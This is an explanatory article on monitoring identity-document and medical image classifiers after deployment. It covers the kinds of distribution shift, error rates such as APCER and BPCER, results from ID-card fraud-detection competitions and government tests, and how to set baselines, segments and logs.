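# Monitoring image classifiers after deployment: new document templates, imaging conditions and types of fraud

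## The document check, its errors and the kinds of shift

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers train it on past images with known classes, then use it to classify new ones. Banks and public offices use such classifiers to check identity documents remotely. A customer photographs a passport or driving licence with a phone, and the classifier estimates whether the document is genuine or forged. Hospitals use the same kind of classifier on X-rays and MRI scans.

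The images change after launch as governments redesign documents, manufacturers replace cameras and scanners, and forgers work out new methods. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. Many shifts do no damage, and a shift counts as harmful only if it raises the model's error above a tolerance the team has stated. Monitoring means detecting distribution shifts and finding out which are harmful, so that the team can act before errors accumulate.

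### From photograph to decision

In a remote identity check, the customer typically submits a selfie and a picture of an identity document, as Ruiz, Tapia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Identity Card Presentation Attack Detection*, a review of 29 studies. The check compares the two faces, and the classifier separately judges whether the document is real.

When a customer photographs a driving licence, the phone's camera turns the card into a grid of pixels. The light in the room, the distance, the lens and the file compression all affect the result. Everything between the object and the stored image is called the imaging conditions. A program then finds the card in the picture, crops away the background, and resizes what remains to the dimensions the classifier expects. According to the survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), resizing and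 recompression can alter the traces that reveal a forgery. An update to the app can therefore shift the data even if every customer keeps the same phone.

The classifier in the main case is a convolutional neural network. Its first layer slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the products. This produces a map for each filter of where one simple pattern occurs, such as an edge or a row of dots. Later layers apply more filters to those maps to detect larger, more complex patterns. Near the end, the network condenses the results into one list of numbers, the embedding, which the last layer turns into a score. In InceptionV3, a widely used network, the embedding has 2,048 numbers. Images that produce similar patterns in the network have embeddings close together, so embeddings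 are useful for comparing new images with old ones.

Training adjusts the network's weights until its scores fit the known labels, without anyone specifying which patterns to use. Patterns that work on documents, according to Ruiz and colleagues, include the dots and banding of a printer, the pixel grid of a screen and the wavy moiré interference it causes in a photograph, and an unnatural edge around a pasted portrait. The weights can come to reflect any pattern that separated genuine from false documents in the training images, including patterns specific to one licence design or one generation of phones.

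The licence's score is between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the image is more likely to be genuine. An image that scores at or above the service's threshold passes. An image that scores below it either fails or goes to a human reviewer, who can overrule the classifier. Some services set a second, lower threshold and send reviewers only the images that score between the two. The error rates below describe the classifier's decisions before any human review.

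### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

A bona fide image is an image of a genuine document that its holder submits honestly. Das and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack by where the false image enters the system. In a presentation attack, the fraudster holds a false document up to the camera: a paper print, a picture on a screen, or a card with someone else's portrait. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera by uploading a file or hijacking the video stream between camera and server. Ruiz and colleagues use "injection attack" more narrowly, for invisible noise that an attacker adds to a digital image to mislead the classifier.

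The route matters because much of what a classifier detects is physical traces, such as printer dots and the moiré from photographing a screen. An injected image may never have been printed or shown on a second screen. It would then have neither trace, and a detector that relies on them may have nothing to detect.

Fraud within each route takes recognisable forms, called fraud typologies, and new ones keep appearing. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake, an underground platform that sold photorealistic fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents. A customer could print such a document and photograph the print, or submit the file directly, so one tool can serve both routes.

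### Two error rates and one threshold

A classifier of this kind can go wrong in two ways, and researchers on identity documents measure them separately:

- APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks that the model accepts as genuine.
- BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of bona fide images that the model rejects as attacks.

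With s(x) for the score of image x and τ for the threshold, *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) writes them as

APCER(τ) = Pr( s(x) ≥ τ | x is an attack )

BPCER(τ) = Pr( s(x) < τ | x is bona fide )

Moving the threshold to lower one error rate can raise the other. Suppose five genuine images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and five attacks score 0.75, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.35, the classifier accepts every genuine image and two attacks, so BPCER is 0% and APCER is 40%. At 0.65, it rejects one genuine image and accepts one attack, so both rates are 20%. At 0.78, it rejects every attack but also two genuine images, so APCER is 0% and BPCER is 40%. No threshold brings both rates to zero because the two groups' scores overlap, and only a classifier that separates the groups better could do so.

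The rate at the crossing point, here 20%, is the equal error rate or EER. Researchers like it because it summarises a detector in one number that does not depend on a chosen threshold, but services rarely want the two errors to be equal. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), a study of identity checks on phones, sets its threshold to reject about 1% of honest users, and warns that a method with a low EER can still accept many attacks at such a setting. Test reports therefore often add the BPCER at a fixed APCER. BPCER20 is the BPCER when the model accepts 5% of attacks, and BPCER100 is the BPCER when it accepts 1%. Rocamora and colleagues, whose work Das and colleagues summarise, adapted a detector to identity cards from four Latin American countries and report an average EER of 3.10% and a BPCER20 of 2.80%. Accepting 5% of attacks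 instead of about 3% therefore spared only three more honest customers in a thousand, too few to justify the extra fraud risk for most banks.

The standard behind these measures, 30107-3, is a biometric one, and ISO/IEC (2023) limits it to attacks at the capture device. Anyone who quotes an APCER for injected images therefore uses the measure outside the standard's scope. The usual convention is to compute APCER for each attack type and report the highest. Under that convention, a detector that accepts 1% of prints and 9% of screen displays has an APCER of 9%, however rare the screens are. A rate pooled over all attacks would be lower and would change with the mix of attacks.

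Developers usually choose the threshold on one set of images and then keep it fixed. The error rates can still change, because they depend on the scores of new images, and those scores can drift.

### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for the image and Y for its true label, genuine or attack. The data as a whole follow a joint distribution P(X,Y), and González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, start from the two ways of splitting it:

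P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) describes which images arrive and how often. P(Y) gives the shares of attacks and genuine images. P(X|Y) describes what attacks and genuine images each look like, and P(Y|X) is the probability that an image of a given appearance is genuine. The kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions change.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. The correct label for each image stays the same, but the model has to classify kinds of images for which it had few or no training examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. In medicine, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as common causes.

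Label shift is a change in P(Y), the proportions of the classes, while the appearance of each class stays the same. Its other names include prior probability shift and target shift. APCER and BPCER are each calculated within one class, so a pure label shift does not change them at a fixed threshold. But if the number of attacks doubles at the same APCER, so does the number of accepted forgeries. Scores interpreted as probabilities also become inaccurate, because a borderline image is more likely to be an attack when attacks are more common.

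Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same appearance now indicates a different label. Taken literally, this definition also covers label shift, which changes the probability of each label for a borderline image. González and colleagues separate the two by requiring that P(X|Y) also change in concept shift but stay fixed in label shift.

The practical events that worry a document-checking team map onto these definitions as follows.

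| Event | What moves | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| New template or new camera | The look of genuine images | Mainly covariate |
| Surge of known fraud | The share of attacks | Label |
| New forgery method, images unlike earlier ones | The range of images that arrive | Covariate |
| New forgery method, images like genuine ones | What a genuine-looking image indicates | Concept |

A template is one official design of a document, for example one issue of one country's driving licence. Documents of the same type and issue vary little, so a redesign changes the appearance of every new card at once. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes the physical thing from the picture of it. By that distinction, a redesign changes the card, while a new phone changes only the picture. A new camera also affects every document that people photograph with it,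 whereas a redesign affects only one. The word "mainly" in the table covers cases where the camera destroys evidence. If its software smooths away the fine dots that used to expose a print, a picture without dots is weaker evidence that the card is genuine, and part of the change is concept shift.

The row on known fraud also holds only if the mix of attacks stays the same. If screen displays triple and prints do not, the attack class as a whole looks different, so P(X|Y) has changed. González and colleagues describe the same pattern in plankton surveys, where a broad class grows because one species within it has multiplied. Their remedy, in principle, is to label the hidden groups, which reduces the case to label shift again. For a document check, that means recording the type of fraud for each confirmed attack as well as the verdict.

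New types of forgery can shift the data in two ways. If a method leaves odd traces, it produces images unlike any the service received before. If it reproduces everything the camera records, its images look the same as those of genuine cards. This is concept shift, because images that were once almost certain to show a genuine card may now show a forgery, and no threshold can separate the two. The service may cause part of this shift itself when it shrinks photographs for the classifier, since that can remove differences that were visible in the originals.

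Concept shift can also happen without a forger. Castro and colleagues distinguish tasks where the image causes the label from tasks where the label causes the image. Editing the photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, but it might change a doctor's diagnosis from the photograph. Document labels can be of either kind. The issuing authority's record of a licence does not depend on the image, but a reviewer's opinion does. If the service gives its reviewers stricter instructions, the same image can get a different label, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift.

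Real events mix the kinds of shift, according to DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the guide to a toolkit for checking image data. The kinds are hard to distinguish using only the model's scores. In medical imaging, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that a change in image characteristics can move a model's outputs much as a change in how common the disease is does. Correcting the outputs for a new disease rate therefore works only if nothing else has shifted. Similarly, a jump in the document check's rejections could mean a wave of fraud or a redesigned licence, and the confirmed labels that would show which often arrive late.

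### The example service

The worked calculations use an invented document check, called the example service. It receives 20,000 images a day, of which 200 are attacks and 19,800 are bona fide. Its BPCER is 2% and its APCER, pooled over all attacks, is 5%. On an ordinary day it wrongly rejects 396 people (2% of 19,800) and accepts 10 attacks (5% of 200). One country's driving licence accounts for 600 of the daily images.

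This invented service has two separate incidents. In Incident A, that licence is redesigned. The new template appears in 200 genuine images a day, and the model rejects 30% of them. In Incident B, 20 of the 200 daily attacks use a new forgery method that imitates the same licence, and the model accepts 80% of those 20.

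## How shift degrades a convolutional classifier

While a classifier's weights and threshold stay fixed, its BPCER and APCER can rise only if new images score differently from earlier ones. In Incident A, the example service wrongly rejects 60 of the 200 daily images of the redesigned licence, compared with 4 at its usual BPCER. In Incident B, it accepts 16 of the 20 new forgeries, compared with 1 at its usual APCER. A single flaw in what the model learned can produce both incidents.

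### Accidental cues

Training can strengthen any pattern that fits the past labels, even if it is unrelated to forgery. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a pattern that only happened to coincide with the right answer.

Suppose every genuine licence in the training set had a green background, and most of the forgeries came from a printer that leaves faint bands. A much simplified classifier might then compute

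z = 2a + 2b − 1, with score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is 1 if the familiar background is present and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the printer's bands are absent and 0 if they are present. With the threshold at 0.8, the results for four images would be as follows.

| Image | a | b | z | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine card, old template | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | Accept |
| Forgery of the old template, with bands | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | Reject |
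| Genuine card, new template | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | Reject |
| Forgery of the old template, from another printer | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | Accept |

The classifier gets the first two images right, and its training data contains only those two kinds. A test on images held back from the same collection would show no errors, because they would have the same background and the same printer. The redesign raises BPCER, and the new printer raises APCER. The model would also start rejecting genuine cards if the licence office switched to a printing process that leaves similar bands.

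Das and colleagues warn that research models can learn features of a particular card template instead of signs that a card is genuine. These models often train on mock-up cards because privacy law keeps real ones out of public collections. Ruiz and colleagues describe a related problem with computer-generated attacks, where the model may learn the traces of the generating program and miss real fraud. Similarly, if one hospital stamps a marker in the corner of its X-rays and also treats more of the sickest patients, a classifier can learn to use the marker as a sign of disease.

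### Fine texture

Many traces of forgery are only a few pixels wide, and the network detects them with filters of about that size. For example, a row of pixels across a print might alternate between dots of brightness 140 and gaps of brightness 100. A filter with the weights −1, 2, −1 gives −100 + 280 − 100 = 80 when centred on a dot and −140 + 200 − 140 = −80 when centred on a gap. It gives 0 on a surface of even brightness, so its output distinguishes the print from plain card.

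If a slight blur replaces each pixel in the row with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, a dot becomes 70 + 25 + 25 = 120 and a gap becomes 50 + 35 + 35 = 120. The row is then flat, so the filter gives 0 everywhere. Halving the width of the image by averaging pairs of pixels has the same effect. The portrait and the lettering are many pixels wide and remain visible after both operations, so a person might not notice the change.

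Routine image preparation can remove even more detail. Tapia, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card*, shrink each cropped card to 384 by 384 pixels for their reference models. A standard card is 85.6 mm wide, which leaves about 4.5 pixels per millimetre. A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per repeat, so nothing finer than about 0.45 mm survives intact. The dots of a 300-dpi printer are less than 0.1 mm apart, so the network has to rely on coarser traces. Some of these may come from the shrinking itself, because sampling fine dots too sparsely can produce broad false ripples. A new version of the resizing software can add or remove these ripples even when the documents have not changed.

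JPEG compression also has mixed effects. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards mainly the fine detail within each block. At strong settings, it can erase printer dots and leave faint edges between the blocks.

Loss of detail tends to raise APCER when the model relies on traces of forgery, because the forgery then looks clean. It tends to raise BPCER when the model relies on the fine security printing of a real card, or when block edges resemble the outline of a pasted photograph. Forgers can also smooth away detail themselves. In DeepID, a 2025 competition on injected images, general detectors of manipulated images averaged between 37% and 58% across their two error rates on swapped faces, where guessing would give 50%. According to Das and colleagues, face-swapping tools blend the join, which suppresses the cut-and-paste traces those detectors depend on.

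Developers can prepare a model for some of this. The reference models in the ID-card competition were trained on copies of images with random blur, brightness changes and compression. This helps with disturbances similar to the simulated ones, but a phone maker's new sharpening routine may not resemble them. Another approach is to measure the photograph's quality before relying on the model's score. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (Grote, Tapia and Rathgeb, 2026) compares quality measures borrowed from face recognition with the performance of three attack detectors on four sets of card images, and concludes that some of the measures could improve detection significantly.

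### Stored normalisation statistics

Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales each filter's output so that later layers receive values in a familiar range. For an output x it computes

y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that filter's outputs, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. The network also keeps running averages of them, and after launch it uses those stored values for every image.

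Suppose a filter's output had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, with γ = 1 and β = 0. If a new phone sharpens its photographs more strongly and the mean rises to 14, a typical output is normalized to (14 − 10) / 2 = 2 instead of 0. Most networks then set negative values to zero. If the outputs follow a bell curve, this step set half of them to zero in training but now does so for only about 2%. The filter now responds almost everywhere instead of selectively, and the layers above it receive combinations of values that never occurred in training. A new hospital scanner with different contrast can disturb an X-ray classifier in the same way.

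This mechanism can push scores up or down. The phone alters images of genuine and false documents alike, so their scores often move together. If the scores fall, BPCER rises and APCER drops, and if they rise, the opposite happens. Where 99% of images are genuine, as in the example service, a fall is much easier to notice because many customers are rejected. A rise leads to a few more accepted forgeries and fewer complaints.

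### High scores for unfamiliar images

The last layer multiplies the embedding h by a list of weights w and adds a constant b, giving z = w·h + b. It then converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the same formula as above. The score measures how far the embedding lies to one side of a boundary between genuine and false, but doesn't indicate whether the training set contained anything similar. If harsh contrast doubles every number in an embedding and b is zero, z might go from 2 to 4 and the score from 0.88 to 0.98, even though the picture contains no more evidence that the card is real.

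A two-class classifier also has no output for "neither", so even a library card or a photograph of a table gets a score, which can be extreme.

New forgery methods tend to raise APCER in this way because they often don't leave the traces that the model associates with attacks. Unfamiliar genuine cards can just as easily get extremely low scores, which raises BPCER. The damage is worse in services that send only middling scores to human reviewers, because the reviewers never see the confident errors they might have caught.

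### Lighting, capture and phones

Measuring how much accuracy a classifier loses under shift requires running the same system in familiar and changed conditions. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) did this for the US Department of Homeland Security in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. They tested nine commercial products that check selfies, not documents, for signs of a mask or a picture held up to the camera. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers photographed themselves with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. All of them used an app that took the picture automatically, and about half also took pictures with staff guidance, once in office light and once in near darkness. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of genuine users, and the testers considered a product acceptable if it rejected less than 3% of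 them on all three phones.

| Condition | Acceptable products | Mean BPCER | Median BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 4% | 0% |
| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 8% | 2% |
| Low light, staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 14% | 4% |

The gap between the means and medians comes from a few very bad results. One product rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Galaxy. Another rejected 44% of Galaxy users in office light but only 16% in low light, so a change that hurts most systems can leave one unaffected or even help it. In a statistical model fitted to all the results, the odds of a wrong rejection are about four times as high in low light and twice as high with automatic capture. A product that rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 5.4% in low light and 2.8% with automatic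 capture.

The low-light result is easier to interpret than the automatic-capture result, because automatic capture also came with warmer, more frontal light, no help from staff, and face-cropping software that differed between iPhone and Android. Any of these could explain part of the increase. Howard and colleagues tested no attacks, so APCER could have risen or fallen in low light. Faces and document surfaces also lose different details in poor light, so the sizes of these effects do not apply to a licence check, and even less to a hospital scanner. The variation between phones probably does matter for documents, because it comes from cameras and software that both kinds of check use.

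### The ID-card competitions

The best public evidence for documents comes from an annual competition organised by Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences, the research institute Fraunhofer IGD and the identity company Facephi. Ten teams from universities and companies registered for the first edition, according to *First Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (2024). The best entry had an equal error rate (EER) of 21.87%, and the organisers' reference models beat every entry.

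The 2025 edition had two tracks. In Track 1, teams could train only on a shared set of 12,000 images of cards for invented people, based on 155 designs from 24 countries. The 3,000 "genuine" images showed cards that the organisers had printed on PVC plastic. The other 9,000 showed cards displayed on screens, paper copies, and cards with altered portraits. In Track 2, teams could train on any data, including private collections of real documents.

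Tapia and colleagues tested all entries on the same hidden test set as in 2024, which held 23,851 images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama, in 20 versions. The teams never saw these images, but they could submit repeatedly and see their scores, and only their best attempts counted. There were 74 submissions in all, so the winning figures probably overstate performance slightly.

| Model | Training images | EER | Genuine cards rejected at 1% APCER |
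|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 winner | 12,000 synthetic | 11.34% | 61.04% |
| Track 1 reference model | 9,606 of the same | 16.51% | 77.11% |
| Track 2 winner, Incode | About 218,000, mostly real | 6.36% | 23.04% |
| Track 2 reference 1 | 267,664 private | 6.07% | 23.64% |
| Track 2 reference 2 | 64,933 private genuine, 55,514 public attacks | 7.10% | 22.68% |
| Track 2 reference 3 | Those of reference 1 plus 55,514 public attacks | 8.86% | 27.64% |

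(The paper's abstract gives the Track 1 winner's EER as 11.44%.) The last column shows that a strict threshold turns away more honest customers than the EER suggests. If the example service were set to accept no more than 1% of attacks, it would turn away about 12,100 honest customers a day with the Track 1 winner and about 4,600 with the Track 2 winner.

Large collections of real documents seem to help a great deal, and the three Track 2 reference models, which share one architecture, suggest that the genuine images are particularly important. All three models used the same nearly 65,000 private genuine images. Reference 2 had barely a quarter as many attack images as reference 1, all from public mock-ups, yet its EER was only one point higher. Reference 3 had the most images of the three and did worst. Tapia and colleagues also conclude that the genuine images make a significant difference.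 Because reference 2's attacks and genuine cards came from different sources, it could have learned to recognise the source instead of the fraud. Its EER is mildly reassuring that it did not rely heavily on this shortcut.

Training data explain only part of the variation in error. The EERs of the Track 1 teams ranged from 11% to 36% on identical images. The Swiss institute Idiap used the same kind of model in both tracks and added about 54,000 images from its own collection for Track 2, mostly real documents from Switzerland and its neighbours. Its EER rose from 14% in Track 1 to 32% in Track 2.

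Part of that jump may come from a change in the labels. The published counts list 8,000 genuine test images and 5,969 prints for Track 1, but 5,000 and 8,969 for Track 2. Most likely, 3,000 images of PVC cards counted as genuine in Track 1 and as print attacks in Track 2, which is how the 2026 rules treat such cards. If so, Idiap's Track 2 model had learned from the shared set to accept cards that the test counted as forgeries. The two winners also faced different tasks, so the gap between them does not show the effect of training data alone.

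Panama's cards were the hardest in both tracks. Tapia and colleagues attribute the Track 1 result to the shared training set having no Panamanian cards. That explanation fits with template-specific learning, but the cards could also be inherently harder to judge.

The test set contained no injection attacks, so the results do not apply to files sent straight to the server. The competition also reports no error rates for the same models on familiar cards, so its results do not show how much of the error came from a shift.

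Tapia, Nieto and colleagues (2026) report in *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* that Incode won both tracks of the 2026 edition, which added passports. The ranking score is a weighted average of the share of genuine documents rejected at 10%, 5% and 1% APCER, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and lower is better. From 2025 to 2026, the winning score fell from 40.48% to 27.82% in Track 1 and rose from 14.76% to 68.71% in Track 2.

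Facephi's *Joint Research Against Document Fraud in Identity Documents* presents the results as a year-by-year fall in errors in both tracks. The Track 2 scores do not support this, and the new passports make it impossible to tell whether detectors got worse. Incode reports a Track 1 EER of 8.42% for its own entry and a median near 24%, and takes the wide spread on identical data as proof that model design decides the outcome. Incode is describing its own win, but the 2025 results show a similar spread.

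### Government tests and unseen cards

The DHS also tests document checks through its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes the 2025 round, in which seven anonymous products checked licences and identity cards from Maryland and California, along with fraudulent documents supplied with help from a DHS laboratory. Only one product met the minimum requirements for both accepting genuine documents and stopping false ones. Another wrongly rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of false ones. A third was more likely to accept a false document than a genuine one, as it rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of false ones.

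These failures occurred on cards from two large American states, which vendors had every reason to prepare for. They suggest that some products perform poorly even before a card is redesigned or a new phone comes out. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) reports that the tests use smartphone images and independent measurements of error rates. The department is now extending the tests to AI-generated documents and deepfakes, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026).

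Das and colleagues have tried something similar on a small scale. They made 140 fake cards by rebuilding the layouts of European and Indian documents, filling in new faces and text with generative editing, and printing the results on PVC. They photographed each card with four devices to produce 560 attack images, then added 136 images of genuine documents. They tested nine publicly available models, none of which had been exposed to these images or the attack templates. Five were specialised detectors, and four were general-purpose models (two versions each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5) prompted to judge the images.

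With the threshold set to accept 1% of attacks (1% APCER), every model rejected at least 73% of the genuine documents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate. At the default threshold of 0.5, GPT-5 rejected only 6% of genuine documents but accepted 37% of attacks. A convolutional detector with two branches rejected 82% of genuine documents and still accepted 32% of attacks. It was trained on public images of laminated paper mock-ups and custom-made plastic cards, so real government cards probably differed from its training data as much as the forgeries did. At 1% APCER it rejected every genuine document, so a few forgeries scored at least as high as the best real card, and any threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject every real card.

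The sample is too small for exact rates. With 136 genuine images, a rejection rate of 73% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The threshold is even less certain, because at 1% APCER it depends on the five or six highest-scoring attacks, and four of those could be photographs of the same card. Das and colleagues therefore call the exercise a stress test, not a certification. Even so, the results fall short of a usable service by far more than sampling error could explain.

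### Transformers and foundation models

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and compares every patch with every other, whereas a convolutional network starts with small neighbourhoods of pixels and combines them into larger patterns. Foundation models, many of them transformers, learn from very large general image collections before developers adapt them to a particular task. Two common ones are CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels.

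There are two reasons to expect such models to withstand shift better. Their pretraining covers far more cameras and scenes than any set of identity cards, and the usual vision transformers normalise each image by its own values, so they have no stored batch statistics to go out of date. However, adapting them to a narrow set of documents can teach them the same shortcuts, and shrinking the image removes the same fine dots. Idiap's version of CLIP received cards at 224 by 224 pixels, a smaller input than the convolutional reference model's.

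Track 1 of the 2025 competition is a useful comparison because all teams had the same training images. Two adapted CLIP models came first and second, with EERs of 11.34% and 14.12%, ahead of the convolutional reference model at 16.51%. But the two entries built on DINOv2 did worse than the reference, at 22.41% and 32.97%. Another team used the same convolutional architecture as the reference and got 21.66%. Cropping, training and tuning therefore seem to matter about as much as the type of network. In Track 2, Incode won with a combination of two convolutional networks and a transformer, and the entries that used only a transformer were far behind.

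Other results don't give a consistent ranking either. In a study by Tapia and Busch, summarised by Das and colleagues, DINOv2 consistently beat CLIP on identity cards and reached an EER as low as 4.33% without any training on the task. In the nine-model test, DINOv2 had an EER of 29.41%, well below the two-branch convolutional detector's 52.14%, although both had trained on subsets of the same two public collections. At 1% APCER, DINOv2 did little better than the convolutional detector, rejecting 97% of genuine documents compared with 100%. GPT-5 had the lowest EER in the test, at 13.77%, although its testers had not trained it on forged cards. In another study from Das and colleagues' survey, Zeng and colleagues found EERs above 45% for smaller multimodal models that they had not adapted to the task.

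So broad early training seems to help on unfamiliar cards in some set-ups, but no model in these results kept both error rates low on them. None of the comparisons reports how much accuracy each type of model loses between familiar and unfamiliar cards. Some foundation models in the 2025 competition also took one or two minutes per image, which Tapia and colleagues consider too slow for a customer waiting to open an account online.

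## Setting the baseline, segments, logs and alarm limits before launch

A team can recognise a shift only if it has recorded what normal traffic looks like. Before launch, it chooses a reference set of stored images or embeddings to compare new ones against. It also decides how to divide the traffic, what to log, and how large a change has to be before someone investigates.

### The reference set

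Training images make a poor baseline because the network tends to score them more confidently than new images. The proportion of attacks is also wrong, since attacks made up three-quarters of the shared training set in the 2025 ID-card competition but are 1% of the example service's traffic. Compared with this baseline, live images would look shifted on the first day, and a team that learns to ignore that gap may also ignore a real change.

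Validation images, which developers hold back from training, avoid the first problem and have known labels. *CheXstray* (2022), a monitoring system for medical imaging, uses them as its reference. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) does the same with X-rays from Massachusetts General Hospital. It uses July to September 2019 for training, October to December for the reference, and the next 18 months for monitoring. This reference covers only one season, so ordinary summer changes could look like a shift. For a document check, the validation images may also predate the current app.

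The first weeks of live traffic can serve as a baseline because they reflect the phones, software and customers the classifier actually handles. But if the service launches with a cropping fault that rejects 5% of honest customers, that rate will look normal in later comparisons. The team should therefore check the results from those weeks against the validation results before using them as the baseline.

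Live traffic also contains fraud that nobody has noticed. In *Layout-Aware Representation Learning for Open-Set ID Fraud Discovery*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) searched 20,448 Canadian documents for unusual groups of embeddings and found 276 physical forgeries. Existing detectors had missed 222 of the forgeries, or about 1% of all the documents searched. The figures come from Persona, an identity-checking company, and nobody outside it has confirmed them.

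Hidden forgeries make later ones look normal. A common test scores how unusual each image is and computes

p = (1 + reference images at least as unusual) / (1 + all reference images)

Suppose the reference set holds 999 genuine images, and 4 of them are at least as unusual as a new forgery. The forgery's p-value is then 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and a test at the 1% level flags it. If the set also contains 30 undetected forgeries, 15 of them at least as unusual as the new one, the p-value rises to 20/1,030, or 1.9%, and the test misses the new forgery.

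*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured this loss on six sets of everyday images. At the 1% significance level, a clean reference set caught 1.17 times as many outliers as one with 1% contamination, 1.55 times as many as one with 3%, and 1.96 times as many as one with 5%. If Incident B had begun before launch, about 2.7% of the accepted images of that licence would be forgeries.

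Simply deleting the most unusual reference images doesn't work, because it also removes some genuine ones. In the same experiments, this raised the false-alarm rate from the intended 1% to between 1.7% and 3.6%. Having people label the 50 most unusual images and removing only the confirmed outliers recovered most of the loss, but this still leaves forgeries that look ordinary in the reference set.

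The first four live weeks are probably the best reference for the example service, once they have been checked in this way. The validation set is still needed as a record of the original error rates.

### Updating the reference

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in online retail, compares new data with two baselines, a fixed set from before the drift and the period just before the new data. The second baseline adapts to harmless changes but can miss a slow change entirely.

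Suppose the example service's rejection rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a week. Chance alone moves the difference between two weeks by about 0.06 points, so comparing each week with the previous one will rarely raise an alarm. After 40 weeks, the rate is two points higher and the service is rejecting 400 more images a day. A fixed reference would show the full rise, while a reference that keeps adding new images, one of the options in *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019), would show only about half of it.

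A team can compare current data with both a recent reference, to detect sudden changes, and a fixed one, to detect slow drift. It should replace the fixed reference only through a recorded decision, for example after approving a new template, because automatic updates would hide slow drift.

The reference also has to be large enough. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, proves that if the reference is too short for a given shift, no amount of new data can make up for it. With n reference images, m new ones and a true rejection rate r, the random error in the difference between the two observed rates is

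√( r(1 − r) × (1/n + 1/m) )

Adding more new images reduces only the 1/m term. At a rejection rate of 3% and with 200 reference images, the error is always at least 1.2 points, so even if the rate doubled, the change could be mistaken for chance. With 5,000 reference images, the minimum error is 0.24 points. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) found in simulations that small baselines can also cause false alarms.

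### Segments

A segment is a part of the traffic that the team monitors separately. This is necessary because a large rise in errors in one segment may barely change the overall average, as in Incident A. The redesigned licence adds 56 wrong rejections a day to the usual 396, which raises overall BPCER from 2% to about 2.3%. In that licence's segment, which has about 594 genuine images a day, the model now rejects 60 of the 200 new cards and about 8 of the 394 old ones, so BPCER rises from 2% to about 11.4%.

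BPCER requires labels, but the team can see the plain rejection rate the same day. The extra 56 rejections are a little over twice the normal daily variation for all traffic, but more than 13 times the normal variation for the licence.

In hospitals, too, average performance can hide a decline in particular groups of patients, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. A hospital would segment results by scanner, site and patient group. For a document check, the useful segments are template, where a redesign shows up most clearly; phone model, for a new camera; app version, for a software release; and country, for a local fraud ring.

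Monitoring every combination of these divisions quickly becomes impossible. Li and colleagues count at least 886 supported layouts in the United States alone. With ten phone families and three app versions, that would make 26,580 segments, which is more than the number of images the example service receives in a day. The service could instead monitor each of 20 templates, 10 phone families, 4 app versions and 6 countries separately, with rare templates pooled. That would make 40 overlapping segments. It should also count images whose template the software does not recognise, since these may include redesigned cards.

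### What to log, and for how long

For each image, the log should contain:

- the time, country, recognised template and phone model
- the versions of the app, the classifier, and the cropping, resizing and compression software, with the threshold in force
- capture quality, such as sharpness, brightness, glare and the card's width in pixels
- the score, the embedding and the decision, including any human override
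- the later outcome, with its date, its source and the type of fraud if someone confirmed any.

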